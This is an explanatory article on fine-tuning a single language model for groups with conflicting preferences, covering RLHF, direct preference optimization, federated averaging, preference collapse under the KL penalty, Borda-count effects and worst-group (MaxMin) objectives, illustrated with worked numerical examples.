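# Fine-tuning one model on groups with conflicting preferences

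## How one model learns from the preferences of many groups

A language model first learns to write by predicting a very large body of text. Its developers then train it on a much smaller set of human judgments about its replies. This second stage, fine-tuning, shapes much of how a chatbot behaves, such as how blunt its replies are or whether they mention religion. The usual method treats the people who give the judgments as if they all had the same preferences, although their preferences often differ.

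Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users prefers a reply that affirms their faith, and another prefers a secular reply, such as a reminder that healing takes time, so no single reply suits both. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ in this way, rather than one averaged set of values.

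A group is a set of people whom researchers treat as sharing preferences. Researchers define groups either by a label, such as country, or by the similarity of people's judgments. A label is only a rough guide to people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that some people in every country leaned traditional and others leaned secular, with the largest number near the middle.

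### Fine-tuning on comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three phases. Developers first train the model to imitate good example replies. They then sample two replies to the same prompt, ask a person which is better, repeat this many thousands of times, and use the answers to train a second model to score replies. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its replies score well on the second model.

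The replies that labelers choose from limit the preferences a group can express. A religious labeler can pick a faith-affirming reply only if the starting model produced one. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies to everyday prompts from 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. When all the sampled replies lean one way, the preference data don't record the groups' disagreement, so a model can't learn about it from those data.

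The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with human choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

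Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. For a comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, this means minimizing the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$.

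In the last phase the developers look for the language model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's replies. The second is the KL penalty: a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. Without it the model could drift into text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a single high-scoring reply. The objective has an exact solution,

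$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal. Take two replies that the starting model produces equally often and that score one point apart. With $\beta = 1$ the fine-tuned model produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other; with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times as often.

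Direct preference optimization avoids training a separate reward model by rearranging that solution to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. A reply's reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before fine-tuning, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels, which lets them train the language model directly on the comparisons.

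None of these formulas includes a variable for who made each comparison. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) add one for the labeler's group in *MaxMin-RLHF*. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the judgments and prefers $y_1$ with probability $p_u$, then a single reward model fits the weighted average $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$, which lies closest to the largest group. Training on all groups' data as if they came from one population is called pooled training. A minority group is one whose preferences are rare in the training data. It need not be a demographic minority. For example, religious people could make up most of a country but few of the labelers.

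### Federated learning

Years earlier, researchers in federated learning had encountered clients (the holders of the training data) whose data differed. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed federated learning at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, as a way to train on what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading it. Clients keep their data and send only model updates to a central server.

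Their method, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model for a while on its own data and sends back the changed weights, the numbers that make up the model. The server averages what comes back, counting each client in proportion to its data, and starts the next round from the result:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

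where client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples.

The same method can fine-tune a model on many groups' preferences if each group takes the place of a phone. The religious users and the secular users keep their own comparisons, each group trains the shared reward model on them, and the server averages the two results. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) train reward models by FedAvg in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, but their clients are individual annotators or simulated users, not groups. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) use groups as clients, one for each country in a Pew Research Center survey. The server sends out the language model's answers, a small preference predictor for each country returns scores rather than model weights, and the server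 combines the scores into one reward.

Federated learning researchers met the problem early because each phone holds one person's data, which can't be pooled with everyone else's. McMahan and colleagues therefore had to treat unrepresentative and unequal client data as part of the setting from the start. A client can also train alone instead of using the shared model, and the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) raised the question of whether a single global model is "even the right goal". *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case. If the clients' best models are unrelated, any single model fails most of them, and each client does best to train alone. Personalized federated learning is a middle option that gives each client its own model while still sharing information among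 clients.

The same problem was hard to see in preference datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of datasets, the HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset from the AI company Anthropic has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt and no breakdown by annotator. Data like these don't show where two people would have disagreed about a reply. Even if they did, a single Bradley–Terry reward model would treat the disagreement as random.

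### Different questions, different amounts of data, opposite labels

Groups' data can differ even when their preferences don't conflict. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists several ways in which clients' data differ. Three matter here, and the groups' preferences conflict only in the third. First, the groups may ask different questions, with one writing mostly about bereavement and another mostly about tax returns. Second, one group may supply 10,000 comparisons and another 200. Third, the groups may give opposite labels to the same pair of replies. For example, when shown two replies to "I'm struggling with a loss," religious users may pick the faith-affirming one and secular users the other.

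Groups' preferences conflict only when the groups give opposite labels to the same comparison. A single model can learn to respond to both grief and tax questions, because nothing in the tax data makes its condolences wrong. When groups differ only in what they ask about, the right answer to a given question is the same for everyone, so the task is, in the survey's words, "at least in principle well specified". The model will be less reliable for a group with little data, but collecting more data from that group or giving its existing data more weight can fix this.

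With opposite labels there is no such remedy. Write $d$ for the score of the faith-affirming reply minus the score of the secular one. The religious group's loss on this pair is $-\log \sigma(d)$, which falls as $d$ rises. The secular group's loss is $-\log \sigma(-d)$, which falls as $d$ drops. Any change in $d$ that helps one group hurts the other, however much data either of them supplies. (A single odd label isn't yet a conflict, since people misread things and click the wrong button. The difference between the groups has to be a steady one.)

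The conflict goes away if the model can tell who is asking. The same prompt from a religious user and from a secular user is then two different inputs, each with its own right answer. Without that information, where the groups' labels conflict, a reward model trained on the pooled data leans toward the group that supplied more comparisons.

### Erasure and negative transfer

Erasure is the outcome in which a model trained on a group's judgments behaves as if nobody had asked that group. Negative transfer is the case in which learning from other groups' data leaves a group worse off than learning from its own data alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made the second idea exact. Let $A$ be a training method, $T$ the group's own data, $S$ everybody else's, and $R$ the expected error on the group's own cases. Negative transfer occurs when

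$$R\big(A(S,T)\big) > R\big(A(\emptyset,T)\big)$$

The method has to be the same on both sides of the comparison, since otherwise the harm might come from the change of method rather than the data. Federated learning researchers use a similar measure. *LINDT* (2020) takes the shared model's performance on a client's data and subtracts the performance of a model the client trained privately. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives both models equal computing budgets and subtracts in the other direction, so a positive number means that joining harmed the client.

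Researchers can test for erasure by removing the group's judgments from the training data and checking whether the model changes. They can also train on only that group's judgments to see whether the model serves the group better, which tests for negative transfer.

An invented example shows that either can occur without the other. Suppose that on 80% of the comparisons that matter to the religious group, the secular group agrees with it because one reply is clearer. On the other 20%, which concern faith, the two groups prefer opposite replies. Suppose a reward model with enough data predicts 95% of the choices of the people it learned from. The table gives the share of the religious group's choices that each reward model would predict correctly.

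| Religious group's data | Trained on the religious group only | Trained on the secular group only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 comparisons | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| As many as the secular group | 95% | 76% | 86% |

A model trained only on the religious group's ten comparisons does little better than chance. The pooled model is right on 95% of the cases where the groups agree and on none of the faith cases, for an overall accuracy of 76%. That is 21 points better than the religious group's own model, so there is no negative transfer. But this is still erasure, because the secular group's data alone would have produced the same 76% and the same preference for the secular reply on every faith question.

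In the bottom row, the religious group has plenty of data. Opposite labels on the faith pairs now cancel out, so the pooled model scores the two replies alike and is right half the time on those pairs. They make up a fifth of the cases, which brings its overall accuracy to 86%. The group's judgments have clearly changed the model, so this isn't erasure, but a model trained only on the group's own data would have reached 95%.

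Wang and colleagues point out that negative transfer depends on how much data of its own a group has. Almost any data from other groups helps a group that has none, while even slightly different data can hurt a group that has plenty. The smallest groups are therefore the least likely to show negative transfer. A developer who checks only whether training with other groups helped them will see a gain, and may miss that their judgments had no effect on the model's answers to contested questions.

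### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Both tests assume that each comparison has a right answer for each group. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three forms of pluralism to describe how a model should handle disagreement.

An Overton-pluralistic model shows the range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Such a model would offer a user struggling with a loss both religious and secular comfort. Sorensen and colleagues think this suits advice, but somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a badly chosen range produces false balance.

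A steerable model adopts a viewpoint when someone specifies it. For example, it affirms the user's faith if told that the user is religious. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints the model may adopt, and a broad label such as "religious" can lead to stereotyped responses.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of that population would give the secular reply, the model gives it 70% of the time. This suits a researcher who uses a model to try out survey questions. It is less clear that it suits a grieving person, who gets only one answer from the distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to make models less pluralistic in this sense. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models from before 2025 with human survey answers, and almost all of them were further from the human distribution after fine-tuning than before. For Gemma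 7B, a Google model, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where zero is a perfect match.

A model can also match the preferences of a whole population while misrepresenting every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of two hypothetical groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that gives each group the other's answers still reproduces the overall 50–50 split exactly.

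Researchers take one of four approaches to training a model for groups with conflicting preferences. Some pool everyone's comparisons and accept the compromise that a single model learns from them. Others, including Chakraborty and colleagues, train a single model to raise the worst-group score, which is the score of whichever group the model serves least well. Others train a shared model and then adapt it to each group, so that religious and secular users, for example, get different versions. The rest train one model to represent the split in people's judgments rather than averaging it away.

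## One model trained on everyone's pooled preferences

Pooled training is the default because most preference datasets don't record which group each labeler belongs to. There are also good arguments for choosing it deliberately.

### The case for pooling

People agree on much of what makes a reply good. Religious and secular users both want condolences that are kind and don't invent facts about the person who died. When groups share a judgment, splitting the data by group only gives each group's model fewer examples of it. This hurts small groups most, such as the religious group in the previous section's example, which had only ten comparisons.

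How much people agree in practice is harder to measure, because a disagreement rate alone can't distinguish different preferences from mistakes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two early projects in which trained labelers disagreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 37% and 23% of comparisons. Much of this could be carelessness. If everyone had the same preferences but picked the wrong reply a quarter of the time, two people would disagree on 37.5% of pairs (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). The rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and a quarter of people really preferred the other reply.

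A pooled model also applies one standard to everyone's replies. It doesn't need to infer a user's religion, so there is no risk of inferring it wrongly. One group also can't end up with a version that is unreliable on medical facts because that group's few labelers were careless.

The philosophical defense of pooling is that a decision affecting many people should maximize the sum of their welfare. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for summing. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains it. Harsanyi assumed that both individual and moral evaluations follow expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. He also assumed that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better if it is better for someone. From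 these premises he proved that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

For the central step, suppose Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. In one gamble, a coin flip decides whether both get their fruit or neither does. In another, the coin decides which one of them gets it. Each has a 50% chance either way, so the two gambles are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. Ann's apple therefore adds the same amount of value whether or not Bob gets his strawberry, which is why the benefits add up.

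Someone who cares about equality can reject this step, because the first gamble guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equal and the second guarantees that they don't. Other critics reject the axioms of expected utility theory. Still others raise what the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection". They accept the theorem but doubt that its utility numbers, which come from rankings of gambles, measure anyone's well-being.

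Rejecting the sum has a cost too. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that serves everyone, points out that under Harsanyi's assumptions any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every single person. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have on reflection.)

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also shows that a weighted sum, give or take a constant, is the only way to combine people's rewards that always gives the same best model, whichever rewards consistent with the comparisons one starts from. Other rules have difficulty because comparisons reveal only the gaps between scores. Adding ten points to all of the religious group's scores changes none of its predicted choices. It also doesn't change which reply has the highest sum, but it can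 change which group appears worst off.

None of this determines how much weight each group gets. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes Harsanyi's rules as "weighted utilitarian", and the weights can range from equal to very lopsided. In pooled training, a group's weight is its share of the comparisons, which depends on whom the developers hired as labelers. If the labelers are unrepresentative contractors, the model optimizes "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

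### Minority labels as errors

Some researchers go further than pooling and try to reduce the influence of minority labels. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this for image generators, which developers also fine-tune on human comparisons. They divide minority labels into mistakes, such as a careless click on the obviously worse image, and "valid but niche preferences", and they argue that both harm training.

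In a pilot experiment, researchers flipped a random share of the labels in a large dataset of image comparisons, then fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the data with direct preference optimization. They scored its images with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. The generator scored −0.15 before fine-tuning and 0.16 after fine-tuning on the original labels. It scored 0.05 with 10% of labels flipped, 0.00 with 20%, and −0.05 with 30%. Flipping 20% of the labels therefore removed about half of the gain.

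This is good evidence that labeling mistakes are harmful, but much weaker evidence about minority tastes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues admit that their flipped labels are "intrinsically different" from real minority ones. Random flips affect every kind of image equally often, while real minority labels depend on things like how hard a comparison is.

They also tested a remedy on the original, unflipped data. Their method saves several snapshots of the model during training and gives a comparison less weight the more the snapshots contradict its label and the more their predictions for it fluctuate. This raised the ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.43, so at least some of the down-weighted labels were probably making the model worse. But ImageReward itself reflects pooled human taste, so a method that discards niche preferences will tend to score well on it whether or not those preferences were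 mistakes.

A filter for unusual labels can discard a preference that a sizable minority shares. In one of their own examples, they asked 25 people to compare two fantasy illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left image and seven the right. The dataset's label favored the right image, so the filter would tend to discard that label, although more than a quarter of the people asked agreed with it.

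### What the reward model learns

The weighted average that a single reward model fits, mentioned in the previous section, is simple to derive for one pair of replies. Let $d = r(A) - r(B)$ be the gap between the scores of replies A and B. If group $u$, with a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons, picks A with probability $p_u$, the average loss is

$$L(d) = -\sum_u \eta_u \big[p_u \log \sigma(d) + (1-p_u)\log \sigma(-d)\big]$$

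Neither logarithm depends on the group, so the sum collapses to

$$L(d) = -\bar p \log \sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \bar p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - \bar p$, which increases with $d$. The loss therefore has a single minimum, where the predicted chance of choosing A, $\sigma(d)$, equals the weighted average $\bar p$.

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who always prefer A, and 20% from people who always prefer B. The average preference for A is 0.8, so the fitted reward gap between A and B is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. Anyone can recover the split from the reward model, because a gap of $\ln 4$ means that it predicts a 20% chance of someone choosing B. At this stage the minority's influence is proportional to its share of the comparisons.

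The reward model can't recover the reason for the split, though. If everybody preferred A but clicked the wrong reply 20% of the time, the fitted gap would again be $\ln 4$. A 20% error rate and a 20% minority can be told apart only over many pairs, because mistakes scatter while a minority's labels cluster on the questions it cares about.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) measured this kind of compromise on real human judgments. It used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. These criteria conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on pairs of replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

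| Reward model's training data | Jailbreaks on which it scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy at predicting helpfulness judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model scored between the other two on both measures. It lost only about four points of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness, which supports the claim that pooling reduces performance only slightly where raters mostly agree. On the contested prompts, its responses fell far short of what the harmlessness raters had asked for. But the raters differed in their instructions rather than their values, so this isn't a direct test of groups with conflicting preferences.

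### How fine-tuning removes the minority

The split usually disappears in the next phase, when developers optimize the language model against the reward model. By the exact solution from the previous section, the odds of A over B after fine-tuning are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{d/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; 4^{1/\beta}$$

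If the starting model produces the two replies equally often, the odds are $4^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ they are 4 to 1, which matches the population. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one, so the fine-tuned model almost never produces B, the reply that 20% of people prefer. The table shows how often it produces B for different values of $\beta$ and different starting models.

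| $\beta$ | Starting model produces B 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 43% | 87% |
| 1 | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 6% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 117,000 |

Without a KL penalty, the model learns to produce only the reply that the majority prefers, however small the majority. Xiao, Li and colleagues call this "preference collapse" and give the example of 51% of labelers preferring one reply. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result as a theorem. With a penalty, a narrow majority has less effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, a 51–49 split makes the preferred reply only about 1.5 times as likely as the other, while an 80–20 split makes it about a million times as likely.

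When the KL penalty is weak, collapse is a result of optimizing the objective successfully rather than a training failure. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* similarly argues that, with a weak penalty, the optimal distribution is itself concentrated on a few outputs. Training for longer, or with a better algorithm, would only bring the model closer to that distribution.

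Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the erasure of minority preferences to the single reward model, and prove a bound on how badly it must misfit a minority. Xiao, Li and colleagues show that a language model can neglect the minority even when the reward model represents the population's preferences perfectly. Both are right, but about different phases of training. A single reward model can't represent each group's preferences separately, but it can represent the split between them, which is then lost when the language model is optimized.

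The starting model also affects the minority's share. At $\beta = 1$, a starting model that rarely produces B cuts that share from 20% to 3%. To see how uneven starting models are, Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. The model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the cause, since every extra word lowers a reply's probability. Comparing individual replies probably overstates the problem for groups, because there are thousands of ways to write a faith-affirming reply, and what matters to religious users is the total probability of all of them.

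### Three or more replies

With two replies, pooling favors the one that gets more votes. The result can be less intuitive with three or more, because the reward model has to give each reply a single score that fits all the comparisons that include it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a reward model is trained on pooled preferences, its scores follow the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. The theorem covers any "hidden context", their term for something that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score.

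The proof extends the derivation above. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero for every reply's score, so each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The reply with the most wins must therefore get the highest score, regardless of how strong anyone's preferences are. Adding a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists, doesn't change the ranking.

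In an example from their appendix, everyone chooses the option with the higher utility to them, and the population has three parts:

| Option | Utility to 60% of people | Utility to 30% | Utility to 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

B gets a higher score than A, even though A has more than twice B's average utility and 60% of people prefer A to B. A beats each of the other options 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C 90% of the time, so its average win rate is higher. It makes no difference to the scores that 60% of people value A at 10 and only barely prefer B to C. If each pair comes up equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.15 points above A's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, the fine-tuned model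 produces B about four times as often as A.

So pooling doesn't always follow the larger group. It also makes the outcome depend on which other replies are in the dataset, since A would beat B if nobody had compared either with C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar example with colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins the Borda count 7 to 6, although most of them rank blue first. Blue would win if green were not an option.

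A minority with a lot at stake can lose in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions, where 80% of users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Pooled training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives the others of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

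No algorithm can always determine from comparisons alone which option is better on average. Suppose half of one population gains 3 from option B relative to A and the other half loses 1, so B is better on average. In a second population, half gains 1 and the other half loses 3, so B is worse on average. If people always choose what is better for them, both populations split 50–50 and produce identical data.

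In practice, people choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices carry some information about the strength of their preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this information helps. They assume each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor $s$ for how sharply people distinguish between options. (They write this factor as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At $s = 5$, someone who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

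If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly $s/2$. At $s = 5$ the exact bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average utility. Pooled RLHF does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about $s$ when nothing ties the model to its starting point. When developers limit how far the model may move, the distortion grows at least exponentially in $s$. These worst cases don't show how pooling does on a typical population. But they undermine the argument from Harsanyi, because his theorem is about summing utilities and pooled training doesn't reliably maximize that sum.

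### What pooling's defenders can reply

The Borda count is arguably a reasonable rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that it satisfies several standard requirements for a voting rule, including that if everyone prefers one option to another, that option must rank higher. It can also protect people from a small group with extreme preferences, because someone who is ten times as upset about a reply doesn't get ten times the influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede this, and warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". But developers rarely choose the rule for these reasons. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that preference learning applies it even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

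Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks replies by average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent across replies and equally variable for every reply. Ordinary noise may well meet these conditions, so defenders of pooling can also argue that the bad cases may be uncommon. Disagreement between religious and secular groups doesn't meet them, because the groups differ far more on some replies than on others.

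In response to the charge that pooling violates nearly all the basic axioms of voting theory, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it satisfies important ones under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the result relies on each comparison having a single evaluator, in which case pooling picks any option that beats every other head to head. Many real datasets do have one evaluator per comparison, but the "majority" on each pair is then one person, so the guarantee is about the dataset and not the population behind it. The same paper also cites a less favorable result. As the number of annotators grows, it becomes almost certain that majorities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

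A utilitarian can also defend the collapse. If the model can't tell who is asking, always giving reply A in the 80–20 case satisfies 80% of users. Giving A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time satisfies only 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So if everyone has the same amount at stake, always giving A produces more total welfare than matching the split. A utilitarian who argues this way can't claim that the model serves the minority, and the argument depends on the stakes being equal. If getting the right reply matters five times as much to the minority, always giving B produces more welfare (0.2 × 5 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 for A), and the comparisons may not show that the stakes differ.

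A developer who wants the model to keep giving the minority's preferred reply can raise $\beta$. In the 80–20 example, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 80–20 split exactly, but only if the model starts out giving both replies equally often. A larger $\beta$ pulls the model towards its starting point rather than towards the population's split, so in the table the minority's share of replies at $\beta = 5$ ranges from 8% to 87%, depending on where the model started. The penalty also applies to judgments that nearly everyone shares. If 99% of people prefer a clear reply to a confused one and the model starts out giving both equally often, then with $\beta = 5$ the fine-tuned model produces the clear one only 2.5 times as often, and the developer loses most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

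Xiao, Li and colleagues propose matching the preference distribution directly. They replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The solution is $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$. If there are two replies and their rewards differ by $\ln 4$, the higher-reward reply gets 80% of the probability and the other gets 20%, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

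In practice, removing the tie to the starting model damaged the text. Perplexity is lower when a model's output is more predictable and, generally, more fluent. OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a perplexity of about 7 after ordinary RLHF but 2,344 after the matching method, when it no longer wrote natural sentences. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose much less, from 5.48 to 7.15. The text probably got worse because nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, and a reward model has never learned to score gibberish reliably.

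Their fix is to match preferences only among replies that the starting model considers reasonably likely, and to keep the ordinary penalty for the rest. The best setting at $\beta = 1$ cut the distance between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, while perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The improvement is partial, and it is in agreement with a reward model rather than with people. The restriction also brings back some dependence on the starting model, so a group gains little if the starting model almost never writes the replies that group prefers.

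Matching also reproduces labelers' mistakes as faithfully as it reproduces minority views, and better engineering won't fix this. If labelers choose the worse of two answers to a tax question 20% of the time, the model will learn to give the worse answer 20% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. Somebody then has to decide which prompts those are, and they can't use pooled labels to distinguish a common mistake from a minority's considered view.

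Another option is to keep one model but combine the comparisons differently. Nash learning from human feedback, which Gölz and colleagues analyze, looks for a model that no other model within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons. Its distortion stays near $s/2$, the best any method can guarantee when each person gives one comparison. In the color example, it would choose blue. With only two replies and an 80–20 split, it still favors the majority's reply, so although it protects average welfare better than ordinary pooling, it gives the minority no special protection.

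Developers could also ask people for numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's true utilities by least squares recovers the average utility. But people may use the rating scale differently, so that one person's 10 is another's 6. People who expect to be outvoted would also have a reason to exaggerate. Labelers already have some incentive to misreport which reply they prefer under the Borda count, and ratings would let them misreport how much they care as well.

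## One model trained to protect the worst-served group

Pooled training optimizes a model's average score, and neglecting a small group can be an easy way to raise it. A developer who still wants one model can train it to maximize its score for the worst-served group instead. Chakraborty and colleagues base their method, MaxMin-RLHF, on the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should maximize the utility of its worst-off member.

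### The egalitarian case

In pooled training, a group's weight depends on how many comparisons it supplied, and nobody chose that number for a moral reason. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) make this argument about phones in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. Suppose the phones available for training are mostly expensive ones, and 70% of their owners are software engineers or other technical users. Most phones in the world are cheaper, and only 5% of their owners are technical. A model that minimizes average loss on the training phones then mostly fits technical users, even though most phone owners aren't technical.

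Their remedy is to prepare for every possible mix of users. If $L_k$ is the model's loss on client $k$, and $\lambda$ is a set of weights that sum to one, training looks for

$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst mix puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss. Protecting against every mix is therefore the same as protecting the worst-served client. This gives a developer who doesn't know who will use the model a reason to adopt the egalitarian rule, even if they don't care about equality.

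Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, called this objective rigid, since it looks only at the single worst client, and noted that its tests covered only two or three devices. Their alternative, q-fair federated learning, borrows from the way wireless networks share capacity. It minimizes

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, L_k^{\,q+1}$$

where $p_k$ is the client's usual weight. Each client's pull on the model is then proportional to $p_k L_k^q$. If one client's loss is twice another's, it gets no extra weight at $q=0$, double weight at $q=1$, and 32 times the weight at $q=5$. Setting $q=0$ gives ordinary pooling, and a very large $q$ gives the worst-case rule. In their experiments the method cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average without lowering average accuracy.

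Group distributionally robust optimization applies the worst-case idea to labeled groups inside a single dataset. Researchers used it for image classifiers and for pre-training language models before anyone applied it to human preferences. In more recent work on federated learning, *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) again treats the true mix of clients as unknown and possibly different from their shares of the data.

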